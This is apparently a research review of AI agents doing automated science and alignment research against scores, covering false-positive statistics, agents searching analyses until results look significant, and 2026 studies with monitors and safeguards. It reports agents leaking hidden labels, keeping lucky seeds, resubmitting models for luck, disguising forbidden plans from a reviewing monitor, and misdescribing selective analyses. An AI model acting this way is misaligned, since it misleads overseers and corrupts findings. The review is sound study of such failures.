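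AlphaEvolve's search kept programs that happened to trick the language model because they scored higher, although nobody had told it to look for such tricks. Training an idea generator against a learned judge also rewards ideas that trick the judge. There is no proven maximum for how interesting an idea can be, so researchers can't detect this by looking for impossibly high scores. The generator that Tong and colleagues trained may have learned to propose better ideas, or to write abstracts that its judge overrates. Carrying out a random sample of its ideas, alongside some from the untrained model, would help show which.

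## Why does rewarding surprise yield false or untestable findings?

HR could treat surprise as a good sign because a proof or counterexample could later settle whether the conjecture was true. None of the five programs that Colton and colleagues compared needed statistical measures, because there was no experimental error to account for.

Most alignment research is experimental, and an effect can appear or vanish depending on which questions are in the test or on the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a training run). A surprising result may therefore be a discovery or just luck, and an agent rewarded for surprise earns the same reward either way.

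### How many positive results are true?

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses. Its tests detect 80% of real effects (a power of 0.8) and give a positive result for 5% of false hypotheses. The 5% rate is the usual standard in many sciences, where researchers call a result significant if its p-value is at most 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no effect.

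If half of the hypotheses are true, the agent gets 400 true positives and 25 false ones. If only 2% are true, it gets 16 true positives and 49 false ones, even though its tests are just as good.

Now suppose the agent runs each experiment ten times and reports the best result. A false hypothesis has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of testing negative all ten times, so 40% of the false hypotheses produce at least one positive result, as do nearly all of the 20 true ones.

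| Share of hypotheses that are true | Tries per hypothesis | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 2% | 1 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | Best of 10 | 20 | 393 | 5% |

This argument takes its form from *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005). If *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses, the share of positives that are true is power × *R* / (power × *R* + false-positive rate). The 2% is an illustrative assumption, not a figure from the paper. One example in the paper, a search through 100,000 gene variants of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia, is much more extreme.

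*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a simpler version, in which a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the power divided by the false-positive rate. With a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the multiplier is 16, so odds of 1 to 49 become 16 to 49. When the agent reports the best of ten tries, the multiplier falls to about 2.5.

The best-of-ten figure assumes independent tries. Ten analyses of the same data overlap, so they would produce fewer false positives than ten new experiments. The calculation also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, as Ioannidis's model does. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) examines this assumption. It fits alignment research poorly, because almost any further training changes a model's behaviour a little. The claim that a method has some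 effect is then nearly always true, so researchers need to test whether the effect is large enough to be useful.

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (2007), Goodman and Greenland objected that Ioannidis's model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis answered in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007) that his equations work for any p-value, but that many fields are stuck with the 0.05 threshold. A stricter threshold makes a large difference. If only 2% of an agent's hypotheses were true, testing 1,000 of them at a threshold of 0.001, with experiments big enough to keep the power at 0.8, would still yield 16 true positives and about one false positive.

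Repeating the experiment also helps, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. If the agent tests its 65 positives once more on new data, about 13 true and 2.5 false ones pass, so 84% of those that pass are true. Retesting the 413 best-of-ten positives once helps less, leaving 16 true and about 20 false.

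### Interest and the audience's assumptions

In his 1971 essay *That's Interesting!*, the sociologist Murray Davis argued that people find a theory interesting when it denies something they had assumed. One of his examples was Durkheim's study of suicide, which traced a seemingly very individual act to the condition of society. Davis thought an audience would dismiss a theory as obvious if it confirmed their assumptions, and as absurd if it denied all of them.

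Davis was describing how theories win attention, which he held has little to do with whether they are true. Using his criterion as a goal rewards contrarian errors. If an audience is right about 98% of what it takes for granted, an agent that denies one of these assumptions at random has a 2% chance of being right. Rewarding the agent for surprise therefore moves it from the first row of the table to the second, and rewarding it for the most striking result moves it to the third.

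Alignment is a young field, and its researchers may be wrong about much more than 2% of what they assume. If 10% of surprising claims are true, 64% of positive results are true when each claim is tested once, but only 22% are when each is tested ten times and only the best result is reported.

### A program rewarded for surprise

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder et al., 2025) describes a system that explores a dataset without a question from the user and is rewarded for surprise. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and the system asks the model several times whether it is true. The system then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis, shows the model the result and asks again. If the model answers "true" two times out of ten before the test and ten times out of ten afterwards, the system's formula puts the model's belief at 25% before and 59% after. Because the belief has crossed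 50%, the hypothesis counts as a surprise, and the system becomes more likely to explore related hypotheses.

Raters with master's degrees or doctorates in science or engineering were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses that the system found when its reward was based on a measured change in belief. The figure was between 11% and 21% when the reward was instead the model's direct answer to whether it found a hypothesis surprising, interesting or useful.

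But a result that surprises an expert may be a false positive. Agarwal and colleagues had people check 175 of the experiments on one dataset, and about 98% were suitable tests with correct code. Such a test still gives a positive result for 5% of false hypotheses, and a false positive shifts the model's estimate just as readily as a true one. The false result then leads to further experiments.

More of the system's surprises went the other way, from belief to disbelief, and these may be even less reliable. Suppose the model is confident of 1,000 hypotheses and 980 of them are true. With a power of 0.8, the tests miss 196 of the true ones and fail to support 19 of the 20 false ones. If the model treats a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none, it will have 215 surprises, but only 19 of them, or 9%, will involve hypotheses that are in fact false.

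Some of the surprises are also trivial. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AutoDiscovery measures surprise against beliefs that ignore its earlier findings. In one comparison, 25% of the hypotheses counted as surprising could be derived from what the system had already found. The paper proposes updating the model's beliefs with earlier results before measuring surprise. This removes repetition, but any false findings among those results will distort the beliefs.

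### Searching until something is significant

An agent can analyse the same data in different ways, which gives it many tries without repeating an experiment. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated trial data for an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

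The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. If these 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of datasets, and an agent could also choose among subgroups and control variables. Each analysis was sound on its own, since the agents' programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time on new datasets with no effect. The false findings came from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. An alignment agent makes the same mistake if it runs an experiment with several random seeds and reports only the best result.

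An agent may do this while denying it. In another test, GPT-6-Luna had to find the most compelling result about immigration and support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and described the extra analyses in its log as a "breadth check", but then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123).

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate how much this kind of selection matters by running the agent again on random parts of the data. They first sort the parts by whether the chosen analysis looks at least as significant there as it did originally. In the immigration case, the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable parts and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. If *p* is the original p-value, the corrected one is

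*p* × 79/500 ÷ (*p* × 79/500 + (1 − *p*) × 32/500) ≈ 0.03

The finding was therefore weaker than it had looked but still significant. In the simulated trial, where GPT-6-Luna had reported an effect in 97 of 99 datasets, the correction cut the rate to 5.1%. However, it took 640 further runs of the agent for each finding. When the programme did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in only about half of the datasets, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

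The correction also depends on the agent choosing the same analysis fairly often. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that a prompt such as "find me something interesting" could lead to so many different analyses that the agent rarely repeats one. The correction therefore works worst for the agents with the most freedom. For research on language models, it will often be simpler to generate new data and run the chosen analysis on them once.

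Similar searches happen in business. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent that helped employees compare product versions sometimes recommended dropping days with unfavourable readings. Some employees had asked for a reason to remove a particular date. Analysts' time used to limit such requests, but an agent can run another comparison with almost no extra work.

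Agents do not always search hard for a favourable result when asked to. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two agents told to pick whichever defensible result best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. Both increases were within the margin of error, but the first agent's overall verdict on the hypothesis still changed. The second agent more often adopted a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two tests was significant, which gives a false hypothesis an extra chance of appearing supported.

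Agents also make mistakes when they have only one hypothesis to test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) tested agents on 425 such tasks from economics, biology and medicine. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 93% of the easy tasks and 58% of the hard ones. In a cancer dataset, it noticed a few extreme values but still used a method sensitive to them, so it reported an association that a more suitable test did not support. Newer models may well do better, but the 5% false-positive rate in the table assumes that the agent always picks a valid test.

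### Claims that could fail

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim has to rule out some possible observation. He admired bold, surprising theories because they rule out more, which gives critics more ways to refute them. But a system that rewards surprise alone does not favor bold claims that can be tested over those that can't. AutoDiscovery partly avoids this problem because it must write a test for every hypothesis. A judge that only reads abstracts lacks this safeguard, so it could reward an unfalsifiable claim about a hidden goal.

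Another philosopher, Deborah Mayo, argues in her account of severe testing that a claim is supported only if it passes a test it would probably have failed if it were false. A single test at the 5% level meets this standard fairly well because a false claim fails it 95% of the time, but a false claim fails the best-of-ten procedure only 60% of the time. GPT-6-Luna found something significant in 97 of 99 datasets that contained no effect, so its procedure barely tested its findings.

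"This training makes the model more honest" is too vague to fail. If the model lies less in one test and more in another, its developer can say that the first test measures honesty and the second measures something else. A testable version could read as follows:

- **The measurement:** The test uses 1,000 new questions that the original model answers correctly when asked neutrally. The user now states a wrong answer first, and the score is how often the model agrees with it.
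- **The comparison:** A second copy of the model gets the same amount of training on unrelated text, with random seeds fixed in advance.
- **The claim:** The honesty training lowers the rate of agreement by at least 10 percentage points, and the share of "I don't know" answers rises by no more than 2 points.
- **The refuting result:** The claim is false if the 95% confidence interval for the reduction lies entirely below 10 points, or if the interval for the rise in "I don't know" answers lies entirely above 2.

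Suppose the comparison model agrees with 30% of the wrong answers and the trained model with 25%. The interval for the reduction runs from about 1 to 9 points, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The training has a statistically significant effect, but the result refutes the claim. An interval from 7 to 15 points would have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

The new claim is much narrower than the old one. It covers only one kind of dishonesty, so a model could pass the test while lying more about its own actions. To claim more, a developer has to state and test more such predictions.

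### Claims of absence

The claim "the model has no hidden goal" is harder to rewrite, because no number of clean tests can establish it. They can only put an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves in similar situations. If it behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 30,000 incidents in 10 million conversations. The limit doesn't apply if the model can tell tests from real use.

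An uninformative test can easily be mistaken for evidence that there is no effect. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same health survey data. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other had to find no connection. Both succeeded, which they present as a case of conflicting conclusions.

The two agents' estimates conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated that depression scores fall by 0.0045 points for each unit of vitamin D. The second estimated a rise of 0.0005, but with a confidence interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had chosen an analysis too imprecise to detect a connection of that size, so its result did not show that there was none.

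A search for hidden goals is informative only if it would probably have found one that existed. Researchers can measure this by giving some models a hidden goal and seeing how often the search detects it. Suppose it finds nine out of ten and never raises a false alarm. If there was a 20% chance that a new model had such a goal, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.4%. This estimate assumes that a goal which arises by accident in training is as easy to find as one that researchers planted, and nobody can check that directly.

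### Agents that try to refute hypotheses

Fa and Culjak propose that agents should spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail, and that no result should count as complete without the best attempt to refute it. Running extra analyses takes an agent very little effort, so it has little reason to leave them out.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses by trying to falsify them. One agent predicts something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true and designs a test for it. This agent sees only descriptions of the available data, so it can't choose a test based on the result. A language model checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent runs it and reports a p-value.

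POPPER converts each p-value into a score (0.5/√*p* in the published example), multiplies the scores together, and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10. If there is no effect and the tests are valid, the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however many tests the agents run. This solves much of the best-of-ten problem, because a failed test lowers the product instead of disappearing from the record.

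Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's error rates by scrambling the data so that no real relationships remained. In three sets of tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses, close to its 10% target, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Its results were similar to those of nine human specialists, who took almost ten times as long. Without the relevance check, it accepted up to 34% of the false hypotheses. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78% of them in one set.

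When few hypotheses are true, these error rates can still let false findings outnumber true ones. If 2% of 1,000 hypotheses were true, a system with 60% power and a 10% false-positive rate would accept 12 true ones and 98 false ones. POPPER would need a stricter threshold to check surprising claims reliably.

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the assumption that there is no effect, not the hypothesis itself. In the published example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune-system protein. The first test looked for physical interactions that the hypothesis suggested and found no evidence of them (p = 1), but this only halved the score. Two later tests raised it to 30.78, above the threshold of 10, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis. No result could have led it to declare the hypothesis false, because the worst outcome was a score that never reached the threshold. An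 agent that followed Popper more closely would have to state before the first test which result would make it give up the hypothesis.

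## What happened when agents did alignment research against a score?

POPPER tests hypotheses that people supply. But in two 2026 studies, researchers at Anthropic let agents decide what to try and scored the results. The first study covered one problem, and the second covered ten and checked more closely how the agents earned their scores.

### Nine agents with a weak teacher

In the spring, Wen and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. The strong model was about eight times the size of the weak one. The two models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

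The score was the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model only matches its teacher, 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels, and negative if it is less accurate than its teacher.

Each agent could train models in its own isolated environment and shared its findings and code with the others. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from these environments. An agent could send its predictions to a separate server for scoring any number of times.

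Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. If the weak model's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 would mean 79.4%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour.

The agents had advantages in this comparison. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also kept to existing methods, and the agents could start from the researchers' versions of those methods.

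Still, the agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, checks how well the weak labels fit the patterns in the strong model's internal representation of the examples, then trains only on the half that fits best. Wen and colleagues describe this idea as "alien" but found most of the others intuitive. They understood and checked the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

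### Transfer to other tasks

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search and the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and code, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They adjusted the settings but not the methods.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on guesses the strong model made before training, which were much worse for code.

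The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

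The method is meant to use the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak model's labels, but in production those preferences were too faint to help. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of measuring them and suspect that a better one might work. But they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents developed them on.

### Four kinds of gaming

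Wen and colleagues found that the agents gamed the score in four ways:

- **Accidental patterns:** The agents found regularities in the mathematics and coding data that gave away many of the correct labels.
- **Lucky seeds:** They tried many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best.
- **Leaked labels:** They recovered some of the hidden test labels from the scoring server.
- **Direct checking:** They worked out the answers to coding questions by testing the code, without using either the weak model or the strong one.

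The leaked labels corrupted the measurement, much as H59 had corrupted Eurisko's record of discoveries. Direct checking left the measurement intact, and the agents' predictions about the code were correct, but those predictions didn't help explain how a strong model can learn from a weak teacher.

When Wen and colleagues patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and kept using the same hacks.

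Test questions from a different source did not reliably expose the gaming either. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the training data also scored well on test data from elsewhere, presumably because it contained the same patterns. The researchers used the chat task for the main experiment partly because it was harder to game. Anthropic says it disqualified the gamed entries it detected. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

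### Ten failures and five safeguards

In August, Chen and colleagues described agents that tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on each kind. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It repeated this until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,601 of the proposed methods.

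The agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions. This prevented some of the earlier hacks, because the researchers ran the tests themselves and the agents never saw the questions. Chen and colleagues added five other safeguards.

The first was to combine several benchmarks so that neglecting any one of them sharply lowered the overall score. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raises a model's score from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. If the last share rises to 0.1, the ordinary average rises only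 to 0.63 but the geometric mean rises to 0.43, so an agent gains most by working on its weakest benchmark.

The second safeguard checked the model's capabilities, since a model can become safer by becoming less useful. It used 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tests. A method failed if, on any of these three sets, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

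This check was fairly lenient. According to the appendices Anthropic published with the study, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. The winning methods made instruction-following worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. More test questions would have narrowed the intervals, and some of those methods might well have failed. The first version of the paper claimed that the methods preserved general capability, but the revised version says they "largely" did.

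As the third safeguard, the researchers hid one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour from the agents. Each hidden benchmark covered the same underlying behaviour in a different setting. The operating system blocked the agents from reading the data, so secrecy did not depend on the agents obeying an instruction.

A high score on a hidden benchmark can still give the wrong impression that a method works in general. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had a team of agents optimise for only one of the three usual benchmarks for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden one, but of the other two, it closed only 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

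When three more teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on benchmarks the teams had not seen. Both experiments support using several benchmarks at once.

The fourth safeguard was code review. Before any training, a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read the agent's program. It rejected methods that used benchmark data and methods that used text written by the agent or any larger model. Without the second rule, an agent could have made the small model safer just by having it copy Claude. If the agent changed its code after approval, it had to submit the code for review again.

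Finally, each agent had to describe its method before seeing any result. The description covered the training data, the settings and the reasons for the method, and the agent could not edit it afterwards. Another monitor compared the description with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way.

Freezing the description stops an agent from inventing a new rationale once it knows the score. But the agents did not have to state what result would count against their idea, so the descriptions are not testable predictions in Popper's sense. Freezing also does not prevent selection. An agent that describes 150 methods honestly can still end up with a winner that owes part of its score to luck, as in the best-of-ten calculation.

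### How much the models improved

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

| Failure | Behaviour the researchers tested | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions planted in a document or tool output | 79% |
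| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group influence the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when the model does not know | 39% |
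| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen ones separately with Petri. In Petri, one model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods improved on the untrained model in almost every comparison. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

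The benchmark scores were less reliable near the top of the ranking. Anthropic audited four methods each for two of the failures, using 100 conversations per method.

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

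On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one, and the lowest-ranked method did worse than no training, despite its positive benchmark score. Most of the improvement in the audits came before the agents reached the middle of the ranking.

Goodhart's law would predict this if the later gains came mostly from luck or quirks of the benchmarks. But small models may only be able to become so safe in half an hour of training. Anthropic also considers a third possibility, that audit results keep improving but too slowly to detect with so few methods.

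### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, all of whom had at least a year's experience of technical AI safety research and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea did. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

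The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap because the score was a geometric mean across benchmarks, so an idea that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. An agent that got a zero could fix the idea in its next attempt. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. For the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to get ahead of the humans. On jailbreaks, five agents worked for 14.5 hours before they beat an untested human idea.

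The agents' lead may therefore come more from repeated testing than from better ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference look larger still, showing that agents close 85% of the deception gap and humans 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human idea, the agents' method is only 20% better.

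Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. They suggest dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. Cost favours this arrangement, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the GPU, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

### Cheating under closer supervision

After each run, another monitor read the full record of the agents' work, including their reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating.

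In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, after a lucky resubmission, and none won.

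These are only the attempts the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues gave no comparable rate, so we can't tell from the two studies whether the safeguards reduced cheating.

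Resubmission seems to be common wherever scores are noisy. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that decided its hidden test was mostly noise and then submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. The scores had risen steadily throughout the run, and the researcher in charge had thought it went well.

### Correcting ten failures at once

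A method that corrects one failure could make another worse without affecting the score. Anthropic therefore ran two further experiments in which agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once for a week. These experiments used larger models, scored with Petri.

Anthropic scored each method by taking the geometric mean of the gap closed on the behaviours that improved, then multiplying it by the share of the ten behaviours that improved. A method that closed 40% of the gap on five behaviours would score 20%, the same as one that closed 20% on all ten. A plain geometric mean would have been too strict, because failing to improve any one behaviour would have reduced the whole score to zero, and the untrained models already behaved quite well in several respects, where there was little left to gain.

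This formula treats a behaviour that gets worse the same as one that doesn't change. Anthropic added a rule that rejected a method if any of the ten behaviours became significantly worse. Another rule rejected models that refused more harmless requests than before.

Without the rule about refusals, the agents would have won with something close to the model that answers "I don't know" to everything. In the experiment on the smaller model, which has 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48% but refused too often. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6%. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had become too ready to refuse.

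The best permitted submission only just passed the refusal check. Anthropic rated refusals from 1 to 10 and rejected a model if its whole confidence interval was above 1.024. The winner's interval began at exactly 1.024. Many of the winners in the main experiment had also lost nearly as much instruction-following ability as the capability check allowed. If passing a check makes a higher score harder to reach, a long search is likely to end close to the check's limit, so the limit has to be a level the researchers would accept.

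In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

This result is impressive for so little data, but the search was now targeting Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to address many more.

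### Did variety help?

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing the weight of training examples. Agents in the other team had no assigned directions. They soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly, and finished with a lower score, though Anthropic notes that this score was still almost three times the human result. With only one team of each kind, chance could explain part of the difference.

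Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a complete human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. All the agents had read the same literature survey, so the experiment shows only that one more idea at the start made no clear difference, not that human ideas are useless.

Anthropic also tried giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. It measured the variety of their methods in bits, where 0 means all recent methods belong to one family and 3 means eight families are equally common. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams whose agents all shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later all the teams were near 0.4. The teams with no human ideas finished with the highest average score, though the difference was within the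 margin of error.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A vague direction gives an agent an area to explore, while an agent can try a finished idea and abandon it in an afternoon. In early trials, Wen and colleagues also found that agents did much worse with a large pool of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude, than with vague directions. Nobody has yet tested vague directions on the ten failures in the second study.

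Without such directions, the agents in the second study mostly refined well-known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. This didn't obviously lower their scores. Across the ten failures, the breadth of the search wasn't clearly related to the score, and the agents achieved about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of each run.

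In its appendices, Anthropic takes this as a sign that the early, exploratory phase is the productive one. But the timing is weak evidence that exploring caused the gains, because the variety of methods declined only slightly over the runs and the easiest gains usually come first in any search.

Limiting the training methods agents could use had a clearer effect. When Anthropic allowed only the simplest form of training on example answers, agents working on sycophancy closed at most 6% of the gap, however freely they could choose or create the examples. Without that restriction, they closed 26%. These were single runs, but the difference is large. A researcher who had let agents change only the data might have concluded that sycophancy was almost impossible to correct.

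Chen and colleagues also tried requiring novel methods. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge searched the web for earlier work and rated from 1 to 100 how unlikely a researcher would be to think of each method. Only methods rated above 60 could proceed to training. A separate panel of three models then rated the winners. The winner's rating rose from 39 without the judge to 64 with it on sycophancy, and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The best human ideas scored 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking.

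| | Gap closed without the judge | Gap closed with the judge | Effect on the Petri audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23% | 34% | Worse |
| Power seeking | 41% | 41% | Much better |

For sycophancy, the new method was more original and scored higher on the benchmarks, but in the audits it was only slightly better than the untrained model, which is a reason to be wary of relying on either originality or benchmark scores. There was only one run with the judge for each failure, so these results can't show how often novelty helps. Agents could also revise and resubmit a rejected proposal without limit, which gave them many chances to find wording that the judge would accept.

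### The restriction to scorable problems

Both studies used problems whose results a computer could score. Anthropic acknowledges that the first problem was "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about hard-to-supervise work, where people may not notice an agent's mistakes, and neither study tests that.

One of the researchers' three answers is that agents don't have to do everything. If they take over the well-defined problems, people have more time for the vague ones. The results support this, at least for problems similar to those in the studies.

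Another answer is that progress on weak-to-strong training could make harder problems manageable. If a strong model can learn reliably from a weak teacher, people might be able to train agents to judge work that people find difficult to judge. But the training method would have to work on new kinds of task, and the agents' second method failed when Wen and colleagues moved it from chat to code. They could see the failure because they had the correct labels for the code, and the same failure could go unnoticed on a task without them.

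The third answer is that measurable failures are a comparatively safe place to start, because each fix is tested on a benchmark. The first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues calls this benchmark objective. The revised version calls the benchmarks only "pre-specified", which is more accurate, because people chose them after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each, and language models grade some of the answers. Setting the benchmarks in advance prevents anyone from changing them to suit a result, but they can still be the wrong standard.

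The approach also depends on someone having already noticed the failure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or very rare failures have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Cotton-Barratt treats that job as separate from running the experiments.

Agents can sometimes do part of that job when a score stops being useful. In one of the runs in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that further training would not remove. Their methods reached the maximum score almost at once. The agents then devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. A second run went much the same way. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of their runs, and think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because there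 was no longer a score to raise.

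## What do agents produce when no score is set?

Most research questions come without a score. An agent that works on one has to choose its own hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and judge when its answer is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

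### Two unpublished papers

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for rented GPUs. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without being given the correct answers, when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate.

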